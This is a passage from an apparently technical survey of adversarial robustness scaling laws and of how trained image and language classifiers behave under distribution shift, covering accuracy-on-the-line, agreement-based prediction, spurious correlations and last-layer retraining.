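Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the gains from size and data separately. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. With $p$ parameters and $n$ images, they fitted the adversarial loss by

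$$\frac{A}{p^{r}}+\frac{B}{n^{s}}+E_0 ,$$

where the constants $B$ and $E_0$ also depend on the quality of the images. Their best model, trained on 300 million images, reached a robust accuracy of 74%. The fitted law predicts a plateau near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

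Larger models did better in this study, but it is a weak test of overparameterisation because each network saw almost every image only once and so had little chance to memorise labels. The fitted formula also cannot show larger models doing worse, since its first term always falls as $p$ grows. With good synthetic images, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.43, so ten times the computation raises the best number of parameters per image by only about 35%.

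*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that average attack success falls by 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a vision model's parameters. This average combines random noise, masks and standard image corruptions, so it measures tolerance of damaged images more than resistance to an attacker who looks for the worst change.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger size alone does not guarantee robustness in language models. Under adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed adversarial-training data for classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42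 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training, a smaller increase than for pretraining.

These results contradict the broad claim that high overparameterisation hurts robustness, but not Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, which applies when width grows on a fixed dataset and training exactly minimises a loss without a penalty. The image studies added a penalty for unstable predictions, and the largest also used a new image at almost every step. The 0.8-point drop at a fixed robustness weight is the closest result to the predicted harm, and tuning that weight reversed it.

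### Which fixed-feature conclusions carry over

| Conclusion for fixed features | With trained features | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without a penalty, adversarial training drives very wide models towards predicting zero | Untested | None of these experiments trains ever wider networks to the exact minimum on fixed data |
| Greater width often hurts under adversarial training | Fails with tuning | The widest networks of Wu and colleagues were the most robust once they had tuned the robustness weight |
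| Robustness costs some clean accuracy | Holds on CIFAR-10 | Tuning the widest network raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 |
| Under ordinary training, width helps once the model can fit its data | Holds for gradients on MNIST, untested for robust accuracy | Zhu and colleagues found smaller gradients in very wide networks |
| Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters | Holds by proof | Bubeck and Sellke's law covers trained networks with bounded weights |
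| Exact fits to noisy labels can stay fragile at any width | Untested | The theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues limits the output weights, so the model need not fit the noise |
| Lazy training keeps the fragility of the random start | Probably fails once the features move | Wang and colleagues found higher robust accuracy when weights moved further |
| A low gradient can mean that the model has learned little | Holds | In the quadratic problem of Dohmatob and Bietti, a fully trained network that is too narrow has a small gradient because it misses part of the target |

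## Distribution shift in trained deep networks

According to a theorem, the in- and out-of-distribution errors of wide random-feature models lie on a straight line. Experiments with trained image classifiers have found a similar linear relationship across many more kinds of model than the theorem covers. On some datasets, however, the relationship disappears or has a negative slope, which the theorem does not allow.

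### Accuracy on a line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested classifiers on new photographs that should have been almost like the old ones. They repeated the procedures behind the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, and gathered 2,000 and 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies, in per cent, lay close to straight lines:

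$$\text{new}=1.69\cdot\text{old}-72.7\ \text{(CIFAR-10)},\qquad \text{new}=1.11\cdot\text{old}-20.2\ \text{(ImageNet)}.$$

In terms of error, the CIFAR-10 line has the same slope of 1.69 and an intercept of 3.7 points. The best network's error rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the weakest model listed, a random-feature model, rose from 14.4% to 26.9%. The better model lost fewer points, but its error grew by a larger factor, as also happens when a random-feature model is made wider under a hard shift.

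*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, including kernel machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests as well as networks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported slopes for neural networks, most of them from the same collection. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

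| Shifted test set | What changes | Models (Miller and colleagues) | $R^2$ (Miller and colleagues) | Slope (Baek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs, collected by Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | another new set of photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
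| FMoW | satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 | 0.95 |

Classical methods fell on the same lines as deep networks, so feature learning cannot be what makes the lines straight.

### Different axes, different models

The slope for CIFAR-10.1 is 1.69 in one study and 0.84 in the other mainly because the axes differ. Miller, Baek and their colleagues plot the *probit* of each accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The probit turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. In plain accuracy, the line of Baek and colleagues has a slope of about 0.8 for models near 50% and about 1.5 for models near 93%. A probit slope below 1 therefore does not make a shift easy in the sense of Tripuraneni and colleagues, whose theorem concerns the squared error of one kind of model as its width changes.

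Experiments also show more regularity than the theorem predicts. In the theory's worked example under the hard shift, widening the model moves the two errors along a line of slope 1.14. According to the exact formula, giving an infinitely wide model five times as much data lowers its errors from 0.109 and 0.162 to about 0.012 and 0.018, a slope of about 1.5. More width and more data should therefore move a model in different directions. But when Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, training time and the amount of data (from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set), all the models stayed on one line for CIFAR-10.2.

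Their own explanation uses a simpler problem and covers more models. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the input be $\mu y$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ in every direction. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(s\|\theta\|))$, so its probit is simply

$$z=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{s\|\theta\|}.$$

Now let the shift replace $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu+b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random unit vector, and multiply the noise by $\gamma$. The new probit is

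$$z'=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z+\frac{b}{\gamma s}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimension, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is of order $1/\sqrt d$. Every linear classifier then lies near the same line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however it was trained. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9% under the shift. The argument predicts an intercept near zero, but the CIFAR-10 lines in the table have intercepts between $-0.2$ and $-0.3$.

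### Predicting accuracy without labels

Measuring an accuracy line requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. They measured *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose the same label, for many pairs of networks. Whenever accuracy closely followed a line on the probit scale, agreement followed nearly the same line. The two slopes differed by less than 0.04 on five of six such shifts and by 0.07 on the sixth, CIFAR-10.2.

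The simplest version of their method has three steps.

1. Measure the agreement of each pair of networks on unshifted and on shifted inputs, and convert both to probits.
2. Fit a straight line through the pairs.
3. Put each network's in-distribution accuracy into that line.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept $-0.205$. A WideResNet-28-10 has 95.9% accuracy on the original test set, which is 1.74 on the probit scale. The line maps this to 1.29, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues measured 89.7%.

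A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Over eight shifts with a strong line, its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two shifts without a strong line, Camelyon17 (the tissue slides) and iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), it was about 5 points. The agreement line was also weak on these two, so a user could have anticipated the larger error. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with random features on Camelyon17, disagreement followed a line but error did not, so a user would have had no such warning.

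Baek and colleagues found that the agreement and accuracy lines matched in both slope and intercept only for neural networks. For random features, kernel machines and other classical models, the two lines differed. Fixed-feature theory predicts different intercepts, but it does not explain why they should coincide once a network trains its features.

Learned features may be what matters here, even if they stay frozen afterwards. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports matching lines for linear classifiers fitted to the frozen features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. The match depended on how the classifiers differed. The average relative error in predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 15% when each classifier started from its own random output weights, and about 36% when they shared a starting point and differed only in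 the order or choice of training examples.

The paper gives no theory for this, but the fixed-feature model suggests one. Gradient descent barely changes the output weights along directions in which the training features barely vary, so the weights stay close to their random initial values there. Classifiers with different initial weights then disagree on shifted inputs that vary in those directions, while classifiers with the same initial weights make the same mistakes and agree too often.

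The same paper found a simpler pattern in language models. It fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several related models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, for question answering and text classification. Although their pretraining texts differed, all of the models lay on one accuracy line for each shift, and agreement predicted their scores with an average error of at most 7% on every shifted dataset. The method was unreliable for models that had not been fine-tuned.

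### Where the line weakens

Adding equal random noise to every pixel is one of the simplest shifts, but it gives one of the weakest trends. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.44 for CIFAR-10 with this noise, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Their Gaussian argument accounts for the difference because it requires the noise to grow by the same factor in every direction. Photographs vary little along many directions, and equal noise overwhelms those directions first. Models that rely on them lose the most accuracy, and a ridge penalty reduces that reliance.

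The random-feature theorem allows any change of covariance, so a different condition fails here. The theorem compares models that differ only in width, so their predictions differ only by random error around a shared average. The models of Miller and colleagues also differed in what they had learned to rely on, and a shift that harms one kind of reliance more than another can scatter their results.

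On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, chance level, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. One possible cause is that images from the same slide resemble each other, so even a large test set contains few independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, and the out-of-distribution accuracies became much more variable. In the fixed-feature theory, test inputs are independent draws and their errors average out.

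Pretraining breaks the independence between the features and the shift. A random $W$ contains no information about the test data, but features learned from a broad collection of photographs may already work under the new conditions. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera positions. On FMoW, where every image is taken from above, pretrained networks were more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch.

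### When better models do worse

The slope in the random-feature theorem is a ratio of two variances, so it is always positive. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports negative slopes on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's last hidden layer provides two features, a core one $c=y+\text{noise}$ and a spurious one $s=y+\text{noise}$, with independent standard normal noise. On the shifted data, $s=-y+\text{noise}$. A classifier that predicts the sign of $wc+vs$ then has probits

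$$z_{\text{in}}=\frac{w+v}{\sqrt{w^2+v^2}},\qquad z_{\text{out}}=\frac{w-v}{\sqrt{w^2+v^2}},\qquad z_{\text{in}}^2+z_{\text{out}}^2=2 .$$

All such classifiers lie on a circle. With $v=0$, accuracy is 84% on both kinds of data. With $v=w/2$, it is 91% in distribution and 67% out of distribution, and with $v=w$ it is 92% and 50%. The target of ordinary training is $v=w$. A poorly trained classifier that also puts weight on useless features lies inside the circle. As long as it relies more on $c$ than on $s$, removing that weight improves both accuracies, so out-of-distribution accuracy can rise and then fall as in-distribution accuracy improves.

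Teney and colleagues saw both trends on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer 100 times per network, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they fitted 24 sets of output weights at once, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

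The choice of models can hide this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling trends merged into a vertical band, like one earlier researchers had reported. Different architectures often learn similar things, so even a large collection may leave out the classifiers that do best under the shift.

In random-feature models, changing the width alone could not produce such a reversal, but changing the training time or the choice of output weights could, because these affect how much the model relies on a misleading cue.

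### Fitting noisy labels

Label noise can turn a rising line into a falling one, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label, and then tested them on data without that added correlation. The result depended on the labels and on how closely the networks fitted them:

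- With clean labels and an exact fit, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together.
- With noisy labels (a noise probability of 0.5) and an exact fit, one fell as the other rose.
- With noisy labels but no exact fit, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller width, they rose together again, though less regularly.

On handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, the trend likewise reversed only at higher noise levels. In these datasets, the reversal occurred only when both the noise and the misleading cue were present.

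Their theory concerns a linear classifier with some features that determine the label and many that are irrelevant. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features. Suppose it puts a weight of size $\tau$ on each of $k$ such features, and the shift moves each feature by an average of $\gamma$ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The output then falls by $k\tau\gamma$ on average, while independent fluctuations in the features add a spread of order $\tau\sqrt k$. The fall grows faster with $k$ than the spread does, so when $k$ is large enough, almost every correct positive prediction turns negative.

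When labels are noisy, more training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on more noisily labelled data had higher in-distribution accuracy but lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

The random-feature theorem allows noisy labels and exact fits, so noise alone does not contradict it. But these networks differed in architecture, learning rate and weight decay as well as width. The test inputs in the theory also have mean zero, whereas the argument for the reversal relies on a shift in the mean that happens to oppose the learned weights, much like the targeted shift of D'Amour and colleagues.

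### Reversals inside a rising average

An accuracy line describes average accuracy over the whole test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for large groups of examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse. They chose the examples using one set of models and checked the result on another.

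For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but $-0.60$ over a selected 55,000 of them (77%). Both can be true because a better model's gains on the other 23% can outweigh its losses on the 77%. If it loses one point on the 77%, it needs to gain only 3.4 points on the rest for its overall accuracy to rise. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs).

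The largest groups with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower varied in size:

| Dataset | Task | Share of the shifted test set | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | detect any abnormality | 75% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | 50% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, two hospitals | detect tumours | 25% and 40% | 944 |
| VLCS | recognise objects | 30% | 4,200 |
| Terra Incognita | recognise animals | 25% | 2,980 |
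| PACS | recognise objects in sketches | 6% | 2,804 |

The comment classifiers were language models from BERT to GPT-2, so the problem is not confined to images.

A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, which partly explains the size of these groups. But random groups of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Groups made up of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not merely difficult or mislabelled. The selected examples also had features in common. In Terra Incognita, for example, the search tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures rather than bobcats in the centre of a daylight photograph.

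A straight line is therefore weak evidence that models ignore misleading cues. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such cues, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had the line, which suggests that these benchmarks barely test for this reliance. Predictions from agreement have the same weakness, since they estimate only average accuracy.

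### Refitting only the output weights

If a network relies on a misleading cue, the cause may be its features or the weights it gives them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these two causes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network normally, froze every layer except the last, and fitted new output weights on a small set of examples in which the groups were equally common, such as a set of bird images with as many waterbirds over land as over water. This recovered much of the accuracy the network had lost on minority groups.

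The second stage has the same form as random-feature training. In the two-feature example, balanced data make $s$ useless for predicting $y$, so the best weights have $v=0$. With these weights, accuracy on the shifted data rises from 50% to 84%, and accuracy on data like the original training set falls from 92% to 84%. The core feature was already present before the second stage, but the old output weights combined it with the spurious one.

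But last-layer retraining works only if the earlier layers keep the core signal $c$ and the spurious signal $s$ separate. If they passed on only the sum $c+s$, the two signals would cancel on the shifted data, and no output weight could do better than guessing. The success of last-layer retraining therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a usable core feature even when the final classifier uses it poorly. It does not suggest that a random first layer would do as well. The shape of a bird is probably a complicated function of the pixels, of the kind that random features learn only at enormous width.

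In the Camelyon17 experiments of Teney and colleagues, both the features and the output weights contributed to the failure at the new hospital. With the features frozen, some output weights did much better there than those from ordinary training, so the features contained useful information that those from ordinary training did not fully use. The ten networks had similar in-distribution accuracy but differed in accuracy at the new hospital, and those differences came from the features.

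Choosing among refitted classifiers is also difficult. On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues found that the stopping point with the highest in-distribution accuracy did not have the highest accuracy under the shift. Someone who refits the last layer therefore needs balanced data for tuning as well as for training, and balancing the data requires knowing which cue is misleading.

A method that works on one dataset may not work on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared methods for reducing reliance on misleading cues and found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.
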